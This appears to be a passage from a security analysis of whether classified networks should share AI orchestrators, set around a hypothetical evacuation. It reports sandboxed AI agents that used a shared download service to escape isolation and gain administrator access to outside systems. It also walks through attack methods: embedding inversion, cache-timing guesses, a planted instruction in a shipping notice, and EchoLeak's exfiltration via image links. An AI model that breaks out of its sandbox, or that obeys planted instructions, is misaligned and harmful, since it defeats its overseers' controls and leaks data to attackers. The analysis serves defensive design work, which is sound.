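Even a working check can reveal that a document exists. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test after the fix, using an email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the contents. Most companies would accept that reply, but on a shared orchestrator a planner would learn from it that a more secret report about the port exists. To prevent this, the search has to exclude documents the user may not see before any matches reach the model.

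*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, reports a test in which moving the permission check into the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, and a system that leaked once in 400 queries could pass the same test by luck. The better reason to trust this method is that the database applies a fixed rule, whereas a model has to make a judgement each time.

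The rule still depends on correct labels. The survey describes other defences that became vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels at random. It also reports that confidentiality filters caught only about 74% of what they should have when users did not name the project they were asking about. Similarly, a planner might ask "is there any reason to leave early?" without naming the intercept.

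Checking the requester's clearance is not always enough. An analyst might ask the orchestrator to draft an update for the planners. The search correctly returns the intercept because the analyst is allowed to read it, but the date then ends up in a message to people who are not. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore let the model retrieve only what everyone involved in an exchange, including the recipients, is allowed to see. This rule also limits the damage if an incoming message contains hidden instructions to search for secrets.

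### Embeddings

A search index shared by both levels could carry information out of the Top Secret side even if the documents themselves stay there. The index contains lists of numbers, known as embeddings, which look like gibberish, so engineers may wrongly treat them as harmless.

John Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) why this is unsafe. Their method works like a guessing game:

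1. A model trained for the purpose guesses the text from its embedding.
2. The researchers run the guess through the same embedding model that produced the original numbers.
3. The guessing model compares the two sets of numbers and corrects its guess.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the numbers nearly match.

"Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text" reports recovering 92% of 32-token passages word for word from their embeddings in its best test. It also reports recovering 89% of patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Exact recovery became much rarer as passages got longer. But a sentence giving the date of an attack fits easily into 32 tokens, and someone who wants only the date does not need to recover every word.

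This is deliberate extraction in a laboratory. It requires someone to obtain the embeddings and have access to the embedding model, although needing the model may not be much of an obstacle. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one and used the result to recover information about the documents.

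Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings defeated their attack with little harm to search, but they did not show that it would defeat an attacker who expected the noise. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several kinds of searchable encryption, and notes that such protections commonly make retrieval slower or less accurate. It is simpler to give embeddings the same classification as their source text and keep them in an index at that level.

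### Caches

A model has to process an entire prompt before it can write the first word of its answer. Many prompts begin with the same instructions or the same long document, so servers keep the intermediate results in a *prompt cache*. When another prompt starts with the same text, the server reuses the stored results and answers sooner.

That saving can reveal a secret. A malicious planner could send the orchestrator a series of guesses ending in "the 12th", "the 13th" and "the 14th" and time the replies. A faster reply suggests that somebody has recently sent the same text. The cache is then a *covert channel*, a path for information that the system's designers did not intend. The attack is difficult because a match has to start at the beginning of the prompt and caches usually store text in blocks, so the planner would also have to reproduce everything before the date.

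Chenchen Gu and colleagues tested 17 commercial services for timing leaks from shared prompt caches in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent prompts from one account, repeated them from another and compared the response times. They found that different customers shared a cache at seven providers, including OpenAI. At least five providers changed their systems after the researchers told them. Gu and colleagues used only prompts they had written, so they showed that the leak existed but did not read anyone else's text. In *I Know What You Asked* (2025), Guanlong Wu and colleagues rebuilt other users' prompts piece by piece on their own server by watching which of many guesses it answered first.

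Caches can also leak by accident. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a post on the engineer's blog tianpan.co, describes the best-known case, from 2023. When a ChatGPT user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, leftover data stayed in a connection to the cache, and the next person to use that connection received it. Over nine hours, some users could see others' names, billing addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. The fault was in a supporting software library, not the model, so testing whether the model reveals private data would not have found it.

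An operator can separate users on a shared server by adding a secret value, called a salt, to each group's cache entries, so that only requests with the same salt can reuse them. tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026) warns that this protection is optional and that most teams leave it off. It also reports that in early 2026 Anthropic stopped sharing caches between workspaces in the same company. Separate caches on separate servers remove the timing signal, but the planners can no longer save time by reusing the analysts' results.

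Agents may pass each other more than their text messages show. In some experimental systems, agents send their cached internal results along with a short message, because the results contain more of the evidence than the message does. A guard that inspected only the message would miss the cached results.

### Logs and processor memory

The shared orchestrator's logs would contain the analyst's request, the translated call and probably the search results. If a technician with only a Secret clearance opened the logs to find out why replies were slow, they could read the date. Crash reports can contain the same text, and so can *telemetry*, the measurements that software sends back to its operator or supplier.

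Companies have exposed such logs by mistake. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a security company, found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chats and secret keys. An isolated network would have kept the public out, but an employee on that network could still have opened the database without the right clearance.

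Logs therefore need the same classification as the most sensitive information in them. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, a Top Secret security team could collect the Secret system's logs as well as its own, since that information moves up, but a Secret team could not collect the Top Secret system's logs.

Processors can also retain data. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits showed in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) that some graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. The researchers ran a language model on an AMD processor, along with a second program that read the leftover data. The second program collected about 181 megabytes for each question to the model, enough to reconstruct the model's answers accurately.

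The flaw affected some processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it in Nvidia's, which are the most common in AI data centres. The attacker also needed to run a program on the same machine. Manufacturers can fix this flaw by clearing the memory between programs. Separate hardware also protects against similar undiscovered flaws, as long as staff do not move a used machine from the Top Secret network to a lower one without sanitising it.

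### Training one model on another's output

Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. The government might have its Top Secret orchestrator write thousands of unclassified planning exercises, then train its Secret orchestrator on them. Reviewers could read every exercise and find no classified information.

Filtering a model's output may not remove all the information it carries. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no such change.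 The researchers got similar results with computer code and written reasoning.

The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. When the researchers used teachers and students built on different base models, the preference usually did not carry over. A short calculation helps to explain why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change Δ_T to those weights gives the teacher its new trait. Let J describe how much the model's output on some input changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, towards the teacher's output, its weights change by

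Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T.

To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The result cannot be negative, so the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. It also covers only small steps, so it does not guarantee that a trait will transfer.

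The evacuation's orchestrators started as copies of one commercial model, so they meet the condition. The experiments showed a student picking up a general tendency, a love of owls, but did not show that a student can pick up a specific fact such as the 14th. A tendency could still matter. If the analysts' orchestrator has become cautious about this port, the planners' version might become cautious too, and nobody at Secret could explain why. Using a different base model for the student would greatly reduce this risk, but it would not protect a date written plainly in one of the exercises. The safest policy is to keep such exercises on the Top Secret network.

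### What separate instances close

| Component | Path to the Secret planner | Evidence (none from classified systems) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model repeats a report from its training | Strong for commercial models; little public evidence on classified fine-tuning | Restrict the model to people cleared for all its training documents |
| Long-term memory | A note from an analyst's session affects a planner's | Strong, from laboratories; both accident and extraction | Separate memories |
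| Retrieval | The orchestrator summarises a report the planner may not open | Strong; laboratory tests and a real label failure | Separate libraries, or a permission check inside the database |
| Embeddings | Someone rebuilds the text from its numbers | Strong for short passages, from laboratories; extraction only | Classify the index like its documents |
| Caches | Reply times confirm a guess, or a fault returns another user's data | Strong; tests of commercial services and a real accident | Separate caches |
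| Logs and telemetry | Support staff or monitoring tools read stored prompts | Real incidents, but few measurements | Classify logs like their contents |
| Processor memory | Another program reads leftover data | One strong laboratory demonstration on certain chips | Separate hardware, or clear memory between users |
| Output used for training | The student picks up the teacher's tendencies | Strong for tendencies, from laboratories; not shown for specific facts | Keep high-side output out of low-side training |

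Separate instances on separate hardware close the paths through long-term memory, retrieval, embeddings, caches and processor memory. The planners' orchestrator then cannot access anything the analysts' orchestrator has stored, so protecting that information no longer depends on the model withholding it under clever questioning. Two instances on one server would not close all these paths, because they could still share a processor or a cache.

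Separation closes the other paths only while people maintain it. Engineers can undo it by copying fine-tuned weights to the Secret network to save the cost of training twice, by sending both networks' logs to one support desk, or by training the Secret model on Top Secret output.

Shared tools can also bypass this separation. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious tool gets an agent to reveal its memory during normal use. Although the agent's memory was isolated, the tool obtained up to 80% of the stored records with no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47% after 20 triggers. If both orchestrators called the same translation service, that service could receive the date even if the government had carefully separated their memories.

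Separating the levels also does not isolate compartments within a level. Two Top Secret analysts with access to different compartments would still use the same orchestrator, so information could pass between them by any path in the table.

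## Should each level have its own AI system, or can one serve them all?

Separate instances keep the intercept away from the Secret planners' orchestrator, but the government has to buy three sets of hardware and keep several copies of the same documents. The alternative is a multi-level system, in which one orchestrator serves all three networks and software checks the label on each piece of information before anyone sees it. Researchers have built and tested label-checking software for AI agents since 2025, and their tests give some evidence of how well this could work.

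### The case for separate instances

The main argument for separate instances is that the boundary does not depend on how the model behaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, makes the general case that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it, because attackers have repeatedly got past models trained to resist them. A second model that supervises the first does not solve this, since attackers can write inputs that fool both. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on AI agents, all of which involved information flowing where it should not have.

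Separation also limits the harm from a wrong label. If a shared library holds a million passages and 99.9% of the labels are right, 1,000 are wrong, and each label that is too low could expose a passage to someone without the clearance for it. On separate networks, a Top Secret passage mislabelled Secret is still on the Top Secret network, where everyone has a Top Secret clearance.

This is close to the Australian Signals Directorate's objection that labels in a multi-level system must stay correct for as long as the information exists. The Directorate last updated that guidance in October 2021, before AI agents were common. Agents probably make the problem harder, because an orchestrator constantly writes new text and every sentence needs a label.

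A single system would also have to meet Top Secret standards throughout, even though many of its users would have no clearance. In the evacuation, shipping agents and aid workers would connect to a machine that holds the intercept. This arrangement would be hard to reconcile with New Zealand's ban on gateways that let data flow directly from a Top Secret network to one below Secret.

### The case for one labelled system

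Ron Wilcom, director of innovation at the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, made the opposite case in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (January 2026). He argues that separate "bins" of classified documents lead to duplicated data, lost context and operational complexity.

All three could happen in the evacuation. The analysts need a copy of the sailing plan to judge which ships the attack threatens. If a ship runs late and the planners revise their version, the analysts may still be using the old one. The planners may receive a deadline without enough background to know whether they could safely miss it by a few hours.

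Wilcom would keep one search index and label every document, and every passage taken from it, with its classification, compartments, source and permitted readers. A search would then return only what the user may see. Wilcom warns that a search that ignored these labels could cause a data spill.

Moving information between separate networks can be very slow. Air University's *Multi-Level Security for Mobile Platforms vs Static Ground-Based Systems*, an undated research question from the US Air Force's 55th Wing, describes people reading Secret material on a Top Secret computer and retyping it on a Secret one. The wing says its systems cannot transfer such files. Cross-domain solutions that can do so exist, so the wing was presumably describing the equipment available to its own staff.

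The US Air Force's AI strategy of April 2026 gives priority to automated multi-level security, according to GovCon Wire's *Why Multi-Level Security Is Critical in the Air Force’s Push*. A spokesperson described the benefit as moving models built on less classified networks up to more classified ones. Bell and LaPadula's rules already allow that, so it does not require a single system for all levels. The service has also ordered $120 million of cybersecurity software to protect data of all classifications at 187 bases, but this does not mean that data from every level will be stored together.

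It is also unclear how much a multi-level system would speed up decisions. *Should the U.S. Navy Adopt a True Multi-Level Security Environment?*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School (Mannix, 2020), lists two questions for future research: whether such a system helps commanders decide faster, and whether the benefit is worth the cost.

Separate instances can provide some of the same benefits. Information is allowed to move up, so the government can copy the passenger lists and the sailing plan to the Top Secret network and let the analysts' orchestrator search everything at once. The copies take up space and go out of date, though frequent updates would keep them more current. Copying upward doesn't help the planners, who need information to come down. A shared system would help them only if its software could reliably identify which of the orchestrator's outputs contain something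 from the intercept.

### How labels follow information through an agent

*Information-flow control* is a way of tracking where information goes inside a program. For an AI agent, the simplest version works like this:

1. Each piece of data receives a label when it enters the system, according to its source.
2. When the agent combines several pieces of data, the result takes the highest level among them and all of their compartments.
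3. The model's context has a label too. Reading something more secret raises it, and reading something less secret leaves it unchanged.
4. Before each tool call, software outside the model compares the label of the data with the label of the destination. If the destination's label does not dominate the data's, the software blocks the call.

The second step applies the same rule that gives a fine-tuned model the combined label of its training documents. *Kairos* (2026) applies the check in the fourth step to everything an agent does, comparing the label of the data with the clearance of whoever would receive it.

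Suppose an analyst asks a shared orchestrator to check the sailing plan against the latest intelligence, correct it if necessary, and remind passengers which gate to use.

| What the orchestrator does | Label of the data | Label of the context afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the request | Unclassified | Unclassified | Allowed |
| Reads the passenger list, which includes gate numbers | Unclassified | Unclassified | Allowed |
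| Reads the sailing plan | Secret | Secret | Allowed |
| Reads the intercept | Top Secret | Top Secret | Allowed |
| Writes "finish by the 13th" in the Secret sailing plan | Top Secret | Top Secret | Blocked |
| Sends passengers their gate numbers | Top Secret | Top Secret | Blocked |

The software correctly blocks the change to the sailing plan, because the deadline comes from the intercept and nobody has approved its release. But it also blocks the gate numbers, which were never secret and which the orchestrator could have sent before it read the sailing plan. Once the orchestrator has read the plan, the software cannot rule out that the model has mixed something from the plan or the intercept into the message, so it has to treat the message as if it contains that material.

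This is why a single Top Secret document can make an agent useless for everything below Top Secret. Similarly, in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), reading one protected record raises the label of the agent's entire context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem "label explosion", in which every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

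A label can also be a list of people who may read the data. When an agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one report and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. These lists suit need-to-know access better than three broad levels do, but the list of readers can shrink with every document the agent adds.

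*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that can slow this down by keeping sensitive or untrusted data out of the main model's context. FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool or have a second, *quarantined* model process it. The quarantined model cannot call tools, and its answer goes into another labelled variable. In the evacuation, the quarantined model could translate the intercept without any of the text entering the main model's context. That context would stay at Secret, and the main model could keep editing the sailing plan.

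This works as long as the main model does not need to know what the intercept says. If it has to decide whether to change the plan, it needs to know at least part of the content. FIDES lets the quarantined model give a very short answer, such as yes or no, and an administrator can write a policy that treats short answers as less risky. However, short answers can be combined to reveal more. If the attack could come on any of 16 days, four yes-or-no questions are enough to find the date, since 2⁴ = 16.

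Another approach is to work out which inputs affected an answer. Costa and colleagues cite a method that identifies the relevant messages and generates the answer again from those alone. If the orchestrator rewrote the gate reminder with only the passenger list in its context, the new message would be Unclassified. This would solve the problem for the gate numbers but not for the deadline, which depends on the intercept.

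### Noninterference

The strictest standard for judging whether label tracking works is *noninterference*. It requires that changing secret inputs does not change anything that a person without access to them can observe.

Suppose the government ran the evacuation's shared orchestrator twice, changing only the date in the intercept from the 14th to the 20th. If the system satisfies noninterference, the Secret planners see exactly the same thing both times, including the sailing plan, the order in which messages arrive and whether the orchestrator asks for more information.

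More formally, write x ≈ₙ y if the inputs x and y agree on everything that an observer at level n may see. A program P satisfies noninterference at that level if

x ≈ₙ y implies P(x) ≈ₙ P(y).

Because a language model's answers vary, the comparison for an AI agent has to be between the probabilities of each output.

Noninterference is a much stronger condition than preventing copying. Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce a weaker property, *explicit secrecy*, which stops secret data from flowing directly into a less secret place but doesn't stop someone from learning a secret by watching what the agent does. If the orchestrator asks the planners for ships' maximum speeds only when an intercept mentions an attack, the planners can infer from the request that an attack was mentioned. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would rule out almost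 any tool that writes to a lower level after the agent has read something secret.

Noninterference, like a strict reading of Bell and LaPadula's rules, would prevent the release needed for the evacuation, because the planners' deadline has to depend on the date in the intercept.

### What four systems guarantee

FIDES and three other systems show the progress in label tracking. All four are designed mainly to stop prompt injection, so they label data by both trustworthiness and secrecy.

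CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model turns the user's request into a program before it reads any outside data, so text in an email cannot add a step to the program. A quarantined model reads the outside data but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

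Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL's tracking can still leak secrets. Their example, adapted to the evacuation, is a program with two unclassified variables, "warn" and "normal", which both start as yes:

1. If the intercept mentions an attack, set "normal" to no.
2. If "normal" is yes, set "warn" to no.
3. If "warn" is yes, send an unclassified message.

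When the intercept mentions an attack, the first step changes "normal", and the software labels "normal" Top Secret. The second step does not run, so "warn" stays at yes and keeps its Unclassified label. The program then sends the message, and anyone who receives it learns that the intercept mentions an attack, although every label looks correct.

Garby and colleagues' own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents that halts a program like this if it tries to change something less secret based on something more secret. They proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that every LLMbda program satisfies a form of noninterference, including programs that a model writes and runs along the way.

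The proof makes one exception: a secret may affect whether a program finishes. Garby and colleagues also proved a limit on how much this can reveal in a single run. If a program fails to finish with probability p₁ for one secret and p₂ for another, the difference between its two sets of output probabilities is at most

(p₁ + p₂)/2.

For example, if the orchestrator always finishes when the attack is on the 20th but gets stuck 10% of the time when the attack is on the 14th, the difference is at most 0.05. But an attacker who can restart the program repeatedly can learn more each time. CaMeL has this weakness because the loop that restarts a failed program is outside the part that tracks labels.

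*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) checks an agent's entire plan before any of it runs. The planning model writes the plan in a restricted language, and a checker follows the labels through every step, including both branches of each "if". If a tool call would break a rule, SPA rejects the plan and does not let the model try again. It also saves results with their labels, so Top Secret information stays Top Secret when the agent uses it later.

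All four systems depend on people getting the labels and policies right. If someone mislabels the intercept as Unclassified, even LLMbda's proof does not protect it. FIDES and SPA also leave some covert channels out of scope, such as the timing of replies. LLMbda's proof covered the tools used in its tests because they were written in LLMbda, but it would not cover the outside systems connected to a real orchestrator.

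### What the protection costs

The researchers tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks such as paying bills and answering email. It includes attacks in which someone hides instructions in the data.

| System | Guarantee | Tasks completed without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | No direct flow of secret data to a lower level | 50% to 65%, depending on the type of task | 41% to 59% |
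| CaMeL | Outside data cannot change the plan; policies apply to each tool call | 67% or 71%, depending on the model | 37.5% |
| LLMbda | Noninterference, except for whether a program finishes | Not applicable, since enforcement is always on | 65% to 75%, depending on the model |
| SPA | No plan runs unless every step passes the label check | 53% | 29% |

The rows can't be compared directly because the researchers used different models and tasks. The CaMeL and LLMbda figures come from Garby and colleagues and cover only 16 banking tasks. Their margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points, so LLMbda's advantage over CaMeL is less certain than it looks.

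Still, enforcement clearly reduces how many tasks an agent completes. In Costa and colleagues' tests, an ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. When they added label checks without any of FIDES's methods for hiding data, these figures fell to 37.5% and 20%. With FIDES, they rose to 52.5% and 47.6%. The checks stopped every policy-breaking attack, whereas 152 attacks had succeeded against the unprotected agent.

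Some accounts of CaMeL are more favourable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls its drawbacks "comparatively modest", and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs comparably to an unprotected agent. Garby and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the settings. Separating planning from reading has a fairly small effect, but turning on the policy checks roughly halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

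None of these tests measured how much performance is lost by keeping classification levels apart. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, they hid data from the main model only if the data was untrusted, regardless of whether it was secret. Girrens and Wang found that most of SPA's losses came from rules against using untrusted data in important actions. On a classified network, the loss would depend on how often the work requires information to move to a lower level. An analyst who only writes Top Secret reports might hardly notice the checks, but an orchestrator running an evacuation across three levels would trigger them constantly.

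Security checks may hinder agents less as models improve. With a newer model, o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, also improved the results by telling the model the rules so that it could plan around them. With o3-mini, their new version finished 59.1% of tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every important action.

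This is a good argument for labels. If software can establish that an action is safe, reviewers can skip it and spend their time on actions that might be unsafe.

### Deciding when to lower a label

The action that needs a reviewer in the evacuation is also the most important one. The deadline in the sailing plan comes from a Top Secret report, so the label-checking software will always block it. A reviewer has to decide whether "finish by the 13th" can have a lower label than the report. Researchers call this *declassification*, although it is closer to what governments call downgrading or sanitising than to making something public.

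Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent ask a person to lower the secrecy label on a piece of data, but left this out because whether declassification is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Their agent instead asks for approval of each action that would send private data out, which is essentially a release gate when the data is going to a lower level. They did include the equivalent for trust, so a user can approve an email once and the agent can then carry out all ten tasks listed in it.

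*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* has a separate model compare the proposed output with the protected records and approve it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. It could approve the gate numbers, but it should reject the deadline, which is necessarily related to the intercept. Relaxing the test would bring back the original problem of a boundary that depends on a model's judgement.

A mathematical proof by Garby and colleagues also does not settle whether one system can serve every level. LLMbda lets a program mark untrusted data as trusted, and they proved that doing so cannot leak secrets. They note that the design could be reversed to let a program lower secrecy labels instead. The proof would then guarantee that lowering a label does not make untrusted data look trusted, but it would no longer guarantee secrecy.

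In their tests, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against their agent, both on a task that asked it to read a file and make the payment described there. The agent's program marked the file as trusted, but an attacker had replaced its contents. The software followed its rules correctly and still sent the money to the attacker. A program with permission to mark summaries as Secret could make the same kind of mistake with the commander's name.

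A multi-level system needs a release gate as much as separate instances do. The system can show a reviewer exactly which sources a draft drew on, but it can't determine whether the draft is safe to release, because that depends on what the reader could infer, which labels don't record.

### How shared systems have failed

Label checks also have to work correctly every day. In early 2026, an ordinary coding error caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise emails that customers had marked confidential. A similar error on a multi-level system could show a Top Secret report to someone with no clearance, whereas on separate networks it could expose the report only to other people on the Top Secret network.

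In September 2025 an internal US Army memo described a more basic failure in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype that brings battlefield data together for commanders. The memo rated an early version as very high risk because any authorised user could open all of its applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the Army could not see what users were doing. After the memo became public, the Army said it had been fixing the weaknesses, and Anduril, the company leading the work, called the memo an outdated snapshot. The case shows how easily a project can start sharing data before it can control who sees it. It does not show that a finished multi-level system would fail, because early prototypes often lack security features.

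Separation can also fail if the separate systems share a service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI was running agents in separate *sandboxes*, isolated environments with restricted network access. The agents shared a service for downloading software packages, which they used to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The agents were trying to complete their evaluation tasks, with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off, and no outside attacker was directing them.

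The incident is a reason not to rely on a model's training or instructions to keep it inside a boundary. It also shows that a shared download server, like a shared tool, can undo separation.

### Labels within a level, separation between levels

A government can combine the two designs by keeping the three networks physically separate and using labels inside each one to enforce compartments and need-to-know. This puts the strongest barrier between classification levels, where a leak would do the most harm. If a label check fails on the Secret network, a planner may see a file from another command. That is still a spill, but everyone involved has a Secret clearance.

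This would also help when two Top Secret analysts with different compartments share an orchestrator, a weakness that separate instances leave open. The orchestrator could start a fresh context for each task, so that reading one compartment's reports does not raise the label on its other work that day. LLMbda supports this with commands that open a temporary copy of a conversation, clear it, and discard it afterwards. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, similarly divide one agent into a trusted part and an untrusted part with fewer permissions. With this division, agents on AgentDojo completed 56% of tasks while resisting attacks, up from 28%.

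Long-term memory needs more care. SPA hides saved results from the planning model but shows it a description of each one so it can find them again. This works well against prompt injection, because an attacker's text stays out of the plan. But the description can itself reveal a secret. An analyst outside the compartment should not see an entry called "date of the militia's attack on the port", even if the date is hidden, so the descriptions would need labels as well.

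For a few compartments, even a rare label error may be too great a risk. The government could give each of these its own instance and use labels for the rest. More instances mean more hardware and more duplicated data, so whether to separate two compartments depends on how much damage a leak between them would do.

Labels could also help when a summary has to leave the Top Secret network. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing people the data's labels and origins when asking for their approval. In the evacuation, the reviewer could see that the deadline in a draft came from the intercept and the ship names from the Secret sailing plan, and concentrate on the deadline. The reviewer should still read the whole draft, because the labels record which documents the orchestrator used, not what a reader could infer from the draft.

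## What can go wrong when a higher network takes in data from below or queries it?

The Top Secret analysts need unclassified information, such as which ships are due and which berths are free, to make sense of the intercept. Bell and LaPadula's rules let this data move up, but Biba's rules treat it as suspect because outsiders may have tampered with it. When an AI orchestrator reads the data, tampering also threatens secrecy, because one sentence in an imported document can change what the orchestrator does with the secrets it holds.

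### How a shipping notice could expose the intercept

Suppose the militia wants to know whether the government has found out about the attack. One of its members posts a shipping notice on a public website, with an instruction to AI systems hidden among the arrival times. Several things then have to happen before the militia learns anything:

1. The unclassified orchestrator collects the notice along with hundreds of genuine ones, and the day's notices move up to the Top Secret network.
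2. The Top Secret orchestrator reads the notice while working out which ships the attack threatens.
3. It obeys the planted instruction, which tells it to put whatever it knows about threats to the port, and how it knows, in its next summary.
4. The summary, now containing the commander's name, gets past the guard and the reviewer and reaches the Secret planners.
5. The name moves down again to the unclassified network and ends up somewhere the militia can see it, such as a message to passengers.

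The militia does not learn the name until it becomes public. If nothing ever left the Top Secret network, the planted instruction could mislead the analysts but could not expose a secret. The Australian Signals Directorate tells designers to consider connections beyond the two networks they are joining, because a spill can continue through any of them.

An attacker who only wants to cause harm needs a shorter path. The instruction could make the orchestrator write "finish by the 15th" instead of "finish by the 13th". A guard looking for secrets would find nothing wrong, because the summary would contain nothing too secret for the planners. The last ships would still be in port during the attack.

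Controls can break the chain at several points:

| Point in the chain | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The notice moves up | Accept only fixed fields, such as ship, berth and time | A field holds a false value in the right format |
| The orchestrator reads it | Have a quarantined model without tools read outside text | The quarantined model gives a false answer |
| The orchestrator looks for secrets | Give each task access only to the reports it needs | Those reports contain the commander's name |
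| The orchestrator writes the summary | Write it in a fresh context that has never held the notice | An earlier session saved the instruction to memory |
| The summary goes to the planners | A guard and a reviewer check it | The altered text looks normal |
| The planners pass information on | Someone makes a separate release decision | The next reviewer trusts the previous one |

Fixed fields and a fresh context are the most dependable of these controls because neither relies on a model or a person noticing something odd, but they limit what the analysts can do. A harbour master's free-text warning about a blocked channel would not fit the fixed fields, and a summary written without the notices could not mention a berth change.

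### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of outside text making an AI assistant expose internal data is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security found in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that began with an email to an employee, phrased as an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files, followed the email's instructions, and put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address and those details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

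The attack got past all three of Microsoft's safeguards against this. A filter for planted instructions missed the email because it read like a message to a person. Software that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise the link format the researchers used. A rule against loading images from unapproved sites failed because an approved Microsoft service could fetch the image for the attacker.

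Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it in June, and customers did not have to do anything. The attack worked on a real product, but Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used it.

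Researchers demonstrated a similar attack in 2025 on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to a Gmail account. A hidden instruction in an email made the tool search the inbox, add what it found to a web address and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen no sign of it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August.

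On an isolated network, Copilot could have read the same email and obeyed it, but the image would not have loaded, so the details would have stayed in the answer until someone released it. Isolation helps a lot here because the attacker needs an approved transfer instead of an automatic web request. But it also slows down repairs, because a fix on Microsoft's own servers would not reach the network.

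### How often planted instructions work

Models vary greatly in how well they resist planted instructions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 11 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The report is from Reflection, one of the eight companies with an agreement to supply the US military's classified networks. Its researchers gave the models ordinary office tasks and hid a message in the results of one of the model's tools, such as the text of an email. The message was written as if it came from the user and asked the model to do something harmful first, such as forwarding a security code to an outsider.

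In two sets of tests, this worked on the most vulnerable model 43.4% and 45.4% of the time. It worked on Reflection's own model, Beam, 3.1% and 3.6% of the time, and on four other models less than 1% of the time in both sets. The researchers then added a short instruction to treat tool results as data and ignore any commands in them. Beam's rates fell to 0.3% and zero, and the highest rate for any model fell to 11.6%.

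An agent could also finish the user's task and carry out the attacker's request in the same session. An analyst who received a good answer about berths would have no reason to suspect that the agent had done anything else.

The researchers used the same message every time, so these figures are too low for an attacker who adapts. Reflection also hired Gray Swan, a security company, to test Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but the attacker could eventually succeed in most scenarios.

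People also break strong models if enough of them try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from Gray Swan, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025.

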